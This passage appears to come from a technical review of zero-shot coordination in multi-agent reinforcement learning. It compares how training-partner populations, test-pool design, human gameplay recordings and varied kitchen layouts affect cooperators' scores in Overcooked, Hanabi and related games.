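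The null results in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation come from five training runs per group size, while Overcooked had twenty. With only five runs, an effect as large as the one in Overcooked would probably not have been statistically significant. But the figures for the other two environments show no sign of a trend, so training with more varied partners probably made little difference there.

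The gains in Overcooked also depend on the kitchen. *ZSC-Eval*, which presents a toolkit for comparing cooperation methods, tested cooperators trained with 12, 24 and 36 partners. It found a clear benefit from larger populations only in kitchens with several recipes, where there are more ways to share the work. Fictitious co-play did not improve between 24 and 36 partners, which the paper attributes to the method having no mechanism to make partners differ. In experiments by Strouse and colleagues, the method's gains levelled off at 32 training runs, or 96 partners.

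Even these gains may not come entirely from the extra partners. *ZSC-Eval* trained cooperators with 12 partners for 50 million steps, those with 24 for 80 million and those with 36 for 100 million. The longer training is sensible because a larger population takes longer to learn, but it means that cooperators with more partners also had more training overall.

### Making large populations cheaper

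A population of separate networks needs memory and computing time roughly in proportion to its size. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole population into one network. Its method, Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), uses a large shared part to process the game so far and a small output part for each partner to choose that partner's actions. A population of 15 partners therefore needs one shared part and 15 small output parts.

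Partners that share most of a network easily end up alike. ScaPT therefore adds a term to the training objective so that when one output part takes an action, training lowers the value the others assign to it in the same situation. The term is a practical substitute for the mutual information between the choice of output part and the action. If all the parts play equally often, this mutual information equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their action probabilities, averaged over situations. When Hui and colleagues left the term out, the partners soon chose the same action almost every time, and the cooperator did worse with unfamiliar partners. When the term had ten times its usual weight, the partners became no more varied and played worse with copies of themselves.

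The team then varied the population size in five-player Hanabi and also used the shared network with two older methods. The table shows average scores, out of 25, for play with agents trained by four ordinary self-play algorithms.

| Partners | Trajectory Diversity | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

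Every method improved up to eight partners and did worse with fifteen. The drop is not certain for every method, because each combination of method and population size had four training runs, with spreads of up to 1.8 points. One plausible reason for the drop is that all runs had the same length, so each of 15 partners supplied about a third as much practice as each of five. Another is that the output parts may be too small to hold 15 distinct conventions. Neither reason would apply to a population of separate agents with a larger training budget, so the experiment doesn't show that 15 partners are too many in general.

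In this game, the ordinary versions of the two older methods could fit only one partner on a server with 128 GB of memory, because each partner needs its own store of past games. They scored 4.2 and 6.7 with partners from outside the training population, while ScaPT scored 11.4. Most of ScaPT's lead comes from having more partners, since the three methods score within 1.6 points of one another when each has eight.

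### How ZSC-Eval builds a test pool

Many papers test a cooperator with partners from the same process that produced its training population. The *ZSC-Eval* team objects that such partners aren't really strangers. In their comparison, populations trained with different seeds, settings and network designs did much the same jobs in the kitchen. Their toolkit builds a separate test pool in three steps:

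1. It trains candidate partners on event rewards, much as Hidden-Utility Self-Play does. At most three events have a weight other than zero, and the reward for a finished soup always counts, in full or at a tenth of its value, to discourage sabotage. A best response learns beside each candidate. The toolkit drops candidates that can't deliver a single soup with their best response.
2. From up to 194 candidates, it selects those whose best responses differ most.
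3. For each selected partner it adds an earlier, weaker checkpoint. The final pool has 20 or 30 members, depending on the kitchen.

The second step uses a measure called best-response diversity. Let $\theta_i$ be the list of how often each event occurs when partner $i$ plays with its best response. The diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix with entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, which is the square of the volume the lists span as vectors. Suppose we count only onions loaded and soups served. Counts of (6, 2) and (12, 4) point in the same direction, so their diversity is zero. Counts of (6, 2) and (2, 6) span an area of 32, so their diversity is 1,024.

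Comparing the responses that partners need brings the selection closer to a coverage set than comparing the partners themselves would, because two unusual partners that need the same help count as one. But a set with more members than there are kinds of event always has a diversity of zero, so the designer's list of events limits how many responses the measure can distinguish.

The toolkit scores a cooperator $c$ with partner $p$ by best-response proximity:

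$$\frac{J(c,p)}{\max_a J(a,p)}$$

In practice, the denominator is the score of the best response trained in step 1. A cooperator that earns 150 of a possible 200 points with one partner and 30 of a possible 40 with another gets a relative score of 0.75 with each. In an average of raw points, the first partner would count five times as much. The methods had lower relative scores with expert partners than with mediocre ones, a weakness that may not show up in raw points. Larger populations also helped less with the experts.

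### Different test partners, different winners

To check the toolkit, the team had 145 people play one round with each of seven agents in two kitchens. They then ranked five of the methods (1 is best) by their scores with people and with three kinds of artificial partner.

| Kitchen and test partners | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Maximum entropy | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
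| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| *ZSC-Eval* pool | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| *ZSC-Eval* pool | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first by score and Hidden-Utility Self-Play fourth when the test partners were self-play agents, but the two swapped places when the partners were people. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.1 across all five methods. It falls to −0.8 when self-play, which came last with both kinds of partner, is excluded.

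The *ZSC-Eval* pool matched the human ranking of four methods in Counter Circuit, but did no better than the human proxy in Coordination Ring. The evidence for its advantage therefore comes from only one kitchen, where a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. The human participants were all between 18 and 35 and were recruited through one university's platform.

The pool may also favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play, because both use similar event rewards. That method ranked first in 13 of the 27 combinations of kitchen and population size. It also ranked first with human partners in Counter Circuit, which suggests that the similarity isn't the whole explanation, but a neutral comparison would need partners from another source.

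### Within one algorithm and across several

The choice of partners matters even more in Hanabi. Hui and colleagues tested two-player agents both with agents from other runs of the same algorithm and with 40 agents from the four self-play algorithms.

| Method | Same algorithm | Other algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 3.8 |
| ScaPT | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 20.1 | 15.6 |
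| Trajectory Diversity | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Other-play | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Self-play | 4.0 | 7.7 |

Off-belief learning scores highest when partners were trained by the same method and lowest when they are outsiders. It steers every training run towards the same way of playing, which works best when the partner has learned to play that way too. The three population methods' scores drop much less with outsiders. Their ranking with outsiders is uncertain because the differences between them are smaller than the standard errors of about 3 points.

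Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, had found the same weakness in off-belief agents. They also doubted that any agent could play well with every Hanabi expert from the first game, because good strategies in the game have so little in common. They therefore let agents keep learning with each new partner and added up the points missed while the agents adapted, which took millions of games.

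The ranking again depended on the set-up. With a varied pool of five partners, an off-belief agent and an ordinary self-play agent started with similar scores. The self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, but the off-belief agent was ahead after 200,000. Nekoei and colleagues point out that the test partners included another off-belief agent, so a good final score for that method was to be expected.

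The problem occurs in Overcooked as well as Hanabi. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that most earlier methods lose many points in Overcooked when their cooperators play with partners trained by a different method, although the method it introduces does not. For Hanabi with human partners, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found that each research team tested differently.

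### One method, three rankings

Together, these choices can change how a method ranks. Fictitious co-play ranked first in the paper that introduced it, usually second or third in *ZSC-Eval*, and fourth of five in the Overcooked test by Teiletche and colleagues.

| | Strouse and colleagues | *ZSC-Eval* | Teiletche and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 1st of 4 | 2nd of 5 with people; most often 3rd of 7 with the test pool | 4th of 5 |
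| Kitchens | Five standard layouts | Nine, three with several recipes | One large room |
| Training partners | 96, from 32 runs | 12, 24 or 36 | 12, from 4 runs |
| Training steps for the cooperator | 1 billion | 50 to 100 million | 4 million |
| Test partners | Human proxy, self-play agents, untrained agents, 114 people | 20 or 30 partners with event rewards, 145 people | Four scripted partners |

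The baselines have also changed since 2021, when fictitious co-play was compared with self-play, population play and an agent trained with imitations of humans. Most of the methods that later outperformed it didn't exist yet or weren't included. The term "self-play" also refers to two different baselines. Strouse and colleagues use it for an agent trained only with its own copy, while Teiletche and colleagues use it for a cooperator trained with four finished self-play agents. The second baseline is fictitious co-play without the checkpoints, and it is much stronger than the first.

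Neither memory nor population size can be the main cause of the difference in results. Both teams gave the cooperator a memory (an LSTM and a GRU), and the cooperator of Strouse and colleagues kept about four fifths of its score with the human proxy when it trained with only 12 partners. The training budget looks more important. It differed by a factor of 250, and the self-play agents in the later study had hardly learned to serve soup. This lowered the cooperator's scores with the scripted partners, because two of the four never fetch an onion and leave the cooperator to do a job it had never practised. This explanation remains an informed guess, because nobody has changed these factors one at a time.

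### What averages and worst cases hide

In the Overcooked test of Teiletche and colleagues, fictitious co-play averaged 41 points, and the version without checkpoints averaged 63. The entire difference comes from the partner that fills and starts the pot, with which they scored 150 and 242 respectively. Both scored 12 with the partner that only fills the pot and 0 with the two that serve, which make up half the pool.

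Averaging over training runs can hide failures too. In the landmark game, where a meeting is worth 2 points, fictitious co-play scored an average of 0.40 with the partner that heads for the farthest landmark, with a standard error of 0.40 over five runs. One perfect run and four complete failures would give the same figures, so it may be that no single cooperator played at the average level.

A worst-case score reveals such failures, but there is more than one way to calculate it. For the same method in the same game, the average score over all four partners is 0.93. Averaging over runs for each partner and then taking the lowest average gives 0.40. Taking the lowest score in each run and then averaging over runs, as Teiletche and colleagues do, gives 0.00, because every run failed with at least one partner.

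The worst-case score also depends on which partners are in the test pool. Adding a partner can lower the score but never raise it, so it tends to be higher with a pool of four than with a pool of thirty. In Forced Coordination, one cook that never moves would reduce every method's score to zero, making the methods impossible to compare by their worst case. But leaving out an awkward but realistic partner could hide the most important failure.

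Designers therefore need a rule for admission. Nekoei and colleagues require every test partner to play well with at least some agent, and want the pool to be diverse in the sense that its members score badly with one another. For $n$ partners in Hanabi, with $C_{ij}$ as the score of partners $i$ and $j$ together, they define diversity as

$$D=1-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{C_{ij}}{25}$$

The first requirement excludes the motionless cook, but neither requirement excludes saboteurs. A pool of saboteurs would have a diversity of 1, the highest possible value.

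*ZSC-Eval* excludes hopeless partners, but its summary score can still hide failures. To make the score more stable, it averages only the middle half of the results. With 20 partners, a cooperator could score zero with five of them without affecting the published score. *ZSC-Eval* also recommends reporting the spread, but the range it suggests covers the same middle half.

### What a paper should report

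For a result to be comparable with others, readers need the following:

- **The training population.** This means the method, the number of separate runs, the checkpoints kept from each, and how well the partners play with their own teammates. "Twelve partners" can mean twelve conventions or four conventions at three levels of skill.
- **The budget.** Training steps for the partners and for the cooperator belong here, along with the cooperator's memory and what it can see. If larger populations train for longer, a second comparison at equal length would separate the two effects.
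- **The test pool and how it was chosen.** Yang and colleagues, for example, selected 12 partners from 24 candidates in one game and from 60 in another, and played five episodes with each partner in both positions, 120 in all. A paper should also disclose any method whose training partners come from the same process as the test partners.
- **The score with each partner in each run.** Beside it should stand the score of that partner's best response, so that a reader can tell a failed cooperator from a hopeless partner. Averages, worst cases and rankings can all be recalculated from such a table, including for a smaller pool that two papers share.
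- **Results within and across algorithms.** Off-belief learning's 23.8 and 3.8 answer different questions, and a paper that gives only one of them leaves readers to guess the other.

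## Human data or none

A training population can be large and varied and still contain no partner that plays like a person. Recordings of people playing together could fill that gap, but researchers disagree about whether a designer needs them.

The case for using recordings of people is that they are a small and particular subset of the partners who could play a game well. Avoiding a collision earns the same reward on either side of the road, so training on that reward can't reveal which side people drive on. People also make their own kinds of mistakes, and the chess comparison with early versions of Leela suggests that half-trained agents make different ones. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) argue in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that methods without human data will fall short wherever the details of human error matter to the task.

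Strouse and colleagues argue that a varied enough population can prepare a cooperator for people without recordings of human play, which are expensive to collect and may raise privacy concerns. A model that learned from recordings of only a few games may behave absurdly in situations those games don't contain.

### Training with an imitated human

Carroll and colleagues started this line of work in Overcooked. They recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split each kitchen's games in half and used behaviour cloning to train an imitator on each half. The cooperator trained with one imitator and was tested with the other, which stood in for a human.

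There was too little data for the imitators to learn from a full picture of the kitchen, so they received 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. They still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

The cooperator began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the imitator. When paired with the human proxy, it scored higher than agents trained in self-play or in a small population, and higher than an imitator did. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. They scored significantly more with the cooperator than with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population agent (p < 0.01). The cooperator scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents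 in the remaining two.

The lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy couldn't do. They also raised another possible explanation for the whole result. An imitator acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have exposed the cooperator to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely because their planning agents could work out a new plan from any situation and still did badly when they expected a perfect partner. But later results from Gessler and colleagues on unfamiliar situations make this explanation harder to dismiss.

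### Repairs for thin data

One remedy is to train with several imitators. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) recorded about 30 games in each of four new kitchens and trained 20 imitators on the same recordings with different random seeds. They compared a cooperator trained with all 20 to one trained with only the best.

The researchers scored the cooperators by their average reward with held-out models of people and by short tests in which the right move is obvious. In one test, the partner stops moving while a soup waits, and the cooperator should deliver it. The 20 imitators improved both scores, but no cooperator in the study passed more than 65% of the tests.

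The gain probably doesn't come from variety among people, since all 20 imitators learned from the same games. They should agree in situations the recordings cover and differ elsewhere, so a cooperator cannot rely on the quirks of one network. Knott and colleagues would have needed far more games to train an imitator for each person. They also tried hand-built models with adjustable planning and pauses, but a population of these usually did no better than a single one, and sometimes worse. They ran no full study with people, because early trials were too noisy to tell the agents apart.

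*Optimal Behavior Prior* starts the imitator with the weights of a self-play agent and then trains it on the recordings, so it only has to learn how people deviate from good play. An imitator's network normally starts with random weights, which amounts to assuming that people act at random until the data show otherwise. The paper assumes instead that people are closer to optimal than to random.

The experiment used a simulated human, which played one game in each of 40 kitchens, half for training and half for testing. A plain imitator delivered no soup in the five evaluation kitchens. Imitators with the new starting point scored much closer to the simulated human, but both kinds predicted its actions about equally well. The simulated human waited in more than half of all steps, so the plain imitator could predict it well by giving waiting too high a probability. Low prediction error is therefore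 weak evidence that an imitator can stand in for a person.

Cooperators trained with the improved imitators scored highest with the simulated human in almost every kitchen, sometimes by a slim margin. Those trained with the plain imitator did worse than self-play. Starting from a self-play agent gives the improved imitators skill, but they still have to learn human conventions from the recordings. For example, the self-play agent might circle the kitchen clockwise when people go the other way.

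### Learning that stays close to human play

A cooperator can still exploit a better imitator. In Hanabi, a cooperator may try a hint that no person would give, so the recordings don't show how the imitator should react. If the imitator happens to play slightly better afterwards, training reinforces the hint, even though it would only confuse a person.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had a remedy for programs that plan ahead. Let $Q(\tau,a)$ be the estimated score after action $a$, given the game so far $\tau$, and let $\pi_h$ be the imitator. The program chooses each action with probability

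$$P(a)\ \propto\ \pi_h(a\mid\tau)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{Q(\tau,a)}{\lambda}\right]$$

This is the policy that maximises the expected score minus $\lambda$ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the imitator. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the program closer to human play and gives less weight to the score. In chess and Go, this kind of search predicted human moves more accurately.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a three-step method for two-player Hanabi on this idea:

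1. They trained an imitator on about 235,000 games from an online platform. With its own copy it scored 19.7 out of 25. They then let it search with several values of $\lambda$, recorded 250,000 new games, and trained a second imitator on those. This one could play at several levels of skill, from 21.8 to 22.7 points.
2. They trained a cooperator with the second imitator, but added a penalty for actions that people rarely take.
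3. During real games, the cooperator also searched ahead, staying close to what it had learned unless the search revealed a serious mistake.

In the second step, the learning rule looks ahead to the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\big[\,Q(\tau,a)+\lambda\ln\pi_h(a\mid\tau)\,\big]$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. The logarithm is negative and grows large for actions that the imitator considers improbable. Suppose people choose one hint half the time, and another, with a slightly higher estimated score, once in a hundred games. The rare hint has to be worth at least $0.1\times\ln 50\approx 0.39$ points more before the cooperator prefers it. The cooperator can therefore depart from human habits, but only for a clear gain.

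### Hanabi with strangers and with experts

In the first study, 56 people of varied skill each played with three anonymous partners: a human expert, a plain best response to the first imitator, and the regularised agent. The table gives average scores. Only the first row includes the scores of two newcomers.

| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the regularised agent |
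| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The evidence only weakly supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion that their agent is a better partner for strangers than experts are. Its lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times the standard error if we treat the games as independent, and the two agents are indistinguishable. The last row is more striking: two experts who share well-known conventions did far better together than either agent did with experts.

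In the second study, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the regularised agent and 21.2 with the plain one (p = 0.097), and reached the full 25 points in 32% and 23% of games, respectively (p = 0.058). Neither difference is conclusive. The team lacked the resources to test the three steps separately.

The plain best response had scored 23.2 with the imitator it trained with, so its score fell by more than six points when it played with the mixed group of people. The regularised agent's score fell by about as much from its score with its own training partner. Even an imitator trained on 235,000 games could not replace such a varied group.

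### Ten minutes of recordings

Both agents in those studies used human data. The best-known evidence that human data isn't needed comes from an experiment by Strouse and colleagues, in which people delivered more soups with an agent trained by fictitious co-play than with one trained alongside a model that imitated humans. But that model had very little data to learn from. The researchers recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen, then used half the data for this model and half for the human proxy. At the speed of their human study, each half is ten minutes of play per kitchen.

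They compare their 12,000 steps per kitchen with the 18,000 of Carroll and colleagues, but only their own figure counts each player's steps separately. Counted the same way as Carroll's, their data comes to 6,000 steps per kitchen, a third as much.

The small dataset does not fully explain why fictitious co-play did better. Their imitators scored higher than the earlier ones in three kitchens and lower in two, so they were not clearly worse players. Agents trained with an imitator also beat self-play agents when paired with real people (p < 0.001). And fictitious co-play did better even with the human proxy, which had learned from the other half of the same recordings.

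But the comparison was also between training with one imitator and training with 96 partners. Without its weaker checkpoints, fictitious co-play lost more than half its score with the proxy, and nobody trained a cooperator with imitators of similarly varied skill. A fairer test would train one cooperator with many imitators, including partly trained ones, and repeat this with ten minutes, two hours and twenty hours of recordings. Strouse and colleagues suggest trying several imitators with human partners.

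Simulated games are easy to produce, while recorded human games are scarce, which is a good reason to compare the two approaches using equal resources. But this scarcity doesn't show that training with varied simulated partners would still work better for a designer who already has a large archive of human games, as the owner of an online game might.

### When recordings are plentiful

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* comes closest to varying the amount of data. Its test partners are human proxies for Hanabi, trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. Entrants may use only a small public sample, but the paper reports a cooperator trained with an imitation agent that learned from the full dataset.

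| Training | Recorded games (two / three players) | Two players | Three players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Best response to an imitator | 1,858 / 1,221 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to an imitator | 101,096 / 46,525 | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With two players, the small sample was enough to beat fictitious co-play, which trained with 144 partners from 36 runs. With three players, the small sample gave almost no advantage, but the full dataset gave a large one.

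The test favours human data because the proxies learned from the same games as the imitator in the last row, and because all those games come from one community with shared conventions. Off-belief learning used no recordings and still did better than training on the small sample. Yet Hui and colleagues found that its agents did badly with partners from other self-play algorithms. An agent can thus do well with human-like partners but fail with a varied set of trained ones, so its results with trained partners are a poor guide to how it will do with human-like ones.

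More data did not make plain imitation reliable either. Three-player imitators trained on the large dataset lost all their lives in about 71% of games with copies of themselves. Further training with a penalty for deviating from human play reduced that rate to 0.3%.

Recent studies with real players mostly don't settle whether to train with human data. None of the training methods Zhang and colleagues describe uses recorded human games, and Chaudhary and colleagues' comparison with GAMMA is about how to generate partners, not how much human data to use.

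A third use of recordings is to extract rules from them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, each controlled by a person. The players were partly competing, because whoever crossed first earned extra points, but a collision penalized both. In successful encounters, the outcome became clear early, one player pushed ahead while the other yielded, and the player with the better position or speed usually went first.

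The team gave these principles to a language model and trained a fast policy to copy its decisions. People paired with this policy scored 43% more than people paired with each other. In games between agents, the policy also beat four imitators trained on the recordings. The imitator trained only on the best encounters did worst of the four, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it never learned to recover from a bad start. Agents trained on the task reward alone also did poorly. But the imitators never played with people, and the study included no agent trained with a varied population, so its results are more relevant to how to use recordings than to whether a designer needs them.

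### Where each route should win

If everybody in the landmark game goes west by custom, knowing this adds little to the follower's score over ten rounds, but it raises the expected score in a single-round game from 0.25 to 1. Recordings of human play are therefore most useful where a cooperator must act on a convention before it has seen its partner follow it, or where a misunderstanding does a lot of harm, as in Hanabi.

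Recorded human games are also more useful if ordinary training rarely finds the custom people follow. A single game between two people would then reveal a custom that even a large population of self-play runs may miss.

The advantage shifts to self-play when people use many different conventions that training finds easily. Suppose there are 20 conventions, all equally common among people and equally likely to emerge in self-play. Five recorded games, each following one convention, would cover 4.5 of them on average, while 100 training runs would find nearly all 20. A single model trained to imitate the pooled recordings may also blend their conventions into a partner that follows none of them.

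A designer with only a few recordings of human play can combine the two approaches, as GAMMA's human-data variant does, by using the recordings to decide which partners from a varied population the cooperator trains with most often. This supplies some of the missing information about how common each kind of partner is. But if no partner in the population follows the human custom, the designer has to train on the recordings directly.

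## Robustness without a partner population: varied tasks and states

The methods described so far all train the cooperator with different partners. But new partners also lead it into unfamiliar states, and Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the cross-play gap in Overcooked to those states. If such states cause most failures, a designer could do without a partner population and use less demanding methods to widen the range of states in training.

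### Failing with nothing to agree on

Gessler and colleagues designed a small game in which conventions don't matter. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal, so he can always be right, whichever button Alice presses. Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed when paired with one another, because each Alice had settled on particular buttons and her Bob had never seen the bulbs for the other buttons. A Bob that trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

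In the landmark game, by contrast, an agent that always goes north practises every round but never meets a partner that always goes west.

Overcooked lies somewhere in between. To find out where, Gessler and colleagues let ten agents play with one another, saved every tenth state, and had each agent practise with a copy of itself, starting from those states. They repeated this ten times without changing the total number of training steps. The table shows the three standard kitchens with a clear gap between self-play and cross-play.

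| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, added states | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, added states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |

The gap nearly disappeared in Forced Coordination, but 60% of it remained in Coordination Ring, where both cooks have to circle in the same direction. Cross-play scores also doubled there, but the gap stayed wide partly because some agents found a faster routine, worth about 300 points, when paired with copies of themselves.

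The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested with each other, so every agent had practised from kitchen states that its future partners helped to create. This is reasonable for diagnosing the gap, but a designer has no such saved states from games with real strangers.

### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Practice from more states should help less when one player has information the other needs. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to create such situations. The cooks see only the tiles around them, the recipe varies, and only one cook can see which recipe is due. The team loses 20 points for a wrong dish. In one type of kitchen, the informed cook can press a button that displays the recipe, but doing so loses points. Another type has no button, but the cooks learn after each delivery whether the dish was right. The third type has neither, so the informed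 cook can only show the recipe by starting to cook it.

The table gives scores for the simpler kitchen of each type. Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, shuffles interchangeable features, which here are the ingredients.

| How the recipe can become known | Self-play agents with own teammate | Self-play agents with strangers | Added states, with strangers | Other-play, with strangers | Fictitious co-play, with strangers |
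| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Feedback after delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Watching the other cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

The added states helped most in the last kitchen, where an ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe, so agents don't need an agreed code. In the other two, self-play agents had invented codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, and an agent doesn't learn another agent's code by practicing from more states. Fictitious co-play did best in those two kitchens, but it scored poorly even when paired with copies of itself (64 and 35), perhaps because its population was small.

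### One partner that acts at random half the time

Taking random actions is the easiest way to reach new states. *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced E3T, which trains the cooperator with a single partner made from the cooperator's own policy. This partner mixes the cooperator's actions with random ones, as in the later method of Ruhdorfer and colleagues, but the share of random actions, $\varepsilon$, is fixed (0.5 in most kitchens). Another network predicts the partner's next move from its last five, and the cooperator receives this prediction as an extra input.

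Training E3T took 1.9 hours in Cramped Room, compared with 7.6 for fictitious co-play and 17.9 for maximum entropy. With human proxies, E3T averaged 114 points over the five standard kitchens, while the two population methods averaged 72 and 90. Twenty people also scored higher with E3T than with a maximum-entropy agent. In a three-player football game, agents trained with random actions but without the predictor scored in 49% of attempts with unfamiliar partners, compared with 7% for self-play agents, though this comparison used only three training runs per method.

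Random actions lower performance when neither player can succeed alone. In Forced Coordination, Yan and colleagues got their best result with $\varepsilon = 0$, which leaves only the predictor. In other layouts, the best $\varepsilon$ depended on the test partner. In Coordination Ring, it was 0.3 with trained agents and 0.5 with the human proxy, which often stands still.

In the landmark game, this method can't teach the cooperator to follow its partner. Suppose the cooperator has come to prefer north. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its partner goes north with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 in every round and otherwise goes to one of the other three landmarks at random. The partner's last choice doesn't help predict its next one, so the cooperator's best response is to keep going north, even though it sees its partner at all four landmarks.

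### Self-play in a new kitchen every time

A designer can also change the task instead of disturbing the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents only with their own copies, but in a different kitchen each episode. This method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), maximises the average of $J_m(c,c)$ over kitchens $m$. A generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places onions, plates, pots and serving counters along them at random, and makes sure that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens.

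The idea is that an agent can't rely on a memorised route if the pot keeps moving, so it has to learn what a pot is for. In Counter Circuit, self-play agents kept to one circuit and used at most one pot. CEC agents moved around more evenly and spent most of their time near the pots, onions and plates. One CEC agent could work with both a self-play agent that moved clockwise and one that moved anticlockwise.

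CEC agents from separate runs averaged 130.5 points when paired with one another in the standard kitchens. Self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored lower, even though they had trained in these exact kitchens and CEC had not. The kitchens weren't entirely new to CEC, since the generator reuses their walls. In 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored no points.

Eighty people then played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They scored significantly higher with CEC than with fictitious co-play (p < 0.001), but highest with E3T. Their ratings favoured CEC, which they found more adaptive and less frustrating. CEC also bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent scores lower when it adapts to a person's poor plan.

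They also tried to add partner variety to CEC, and the cross-play average in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They added E3T's half-random partner rather than a population, so this result is weak evidence about partner populations. After two billion steps, the combined agent earned only about half of CEC's training reward, and they suspect that it needed a larger network and more training time. The random actions may also have done direct harm, because a fifth of the generated kitchens have the walls of Forced Coordination, the one standard kitchen where Yan and colleagues had turned random actions off.

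### Conventions that survive a change of scene

Moving objects around breaks any convention tied to a place, such as "red goes to the top square", but not one that works as a general rule. In a small test game by Jha and colleagues, two agents had to stand on two different green squares, and CEC agents reached 0.93 of the maximum score with strangers. A second version added a pair of pink squares as an alternative, so the agents also had to agree on a colour. Both "prefer green" and "prefer pink" work wherever the squares are, so moving the squares doesn't settle which rule agents learn. The score with strangers dropped to 0.40, still above the 0.25 of fictitious co-play.

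Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a foraging task with two goals, where both agents must reach the same goal and stay there. CEC agents coped well with goals in new places but did worse with new partners. When both the partners and the goal locations were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with variety in both.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports an extreme case in which four agents start in the centre of a small grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. E3T agents scored 990 points with their own teammates but 131 with strangers. Fictitious co-play scored 236 with strangers, and maximum entropy and GAMMA scored at most 146. The paper's own method scored 957. It changes the partner's task in order to change its convention, which worked here when random actions alone had not. During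 training, the partner loses points for going near certain states, which change each time, so it has to find another way to complete the task. The cooperator isn't told which states are blocked.

### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), the method of Zhang and colleagues, combines the two approaches. They trained agents as in CEC, froze copies of six of them at three stages of training, then trained a cooperator with the resulting 18 partners in generated kitchens. Conventions survived in Overcooked as well, even though the partners had trained in many different kitchens. In one situation in Coordination Ring, some of them preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

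CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them, and it also beat CEC in 100 new ones. In the study with 73 people, each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. People scored significantly higher with CECP than with any of the other five agents, including CEC, CoMeDi and fictitious co-play. They also rated it as more adaptive and less obstructive. The study did not include E3T, and people had scored higher with E3T than with CEC in the earlier study, so it is still unclear whether E3T or CECP is the better partner for people in these kitchens.

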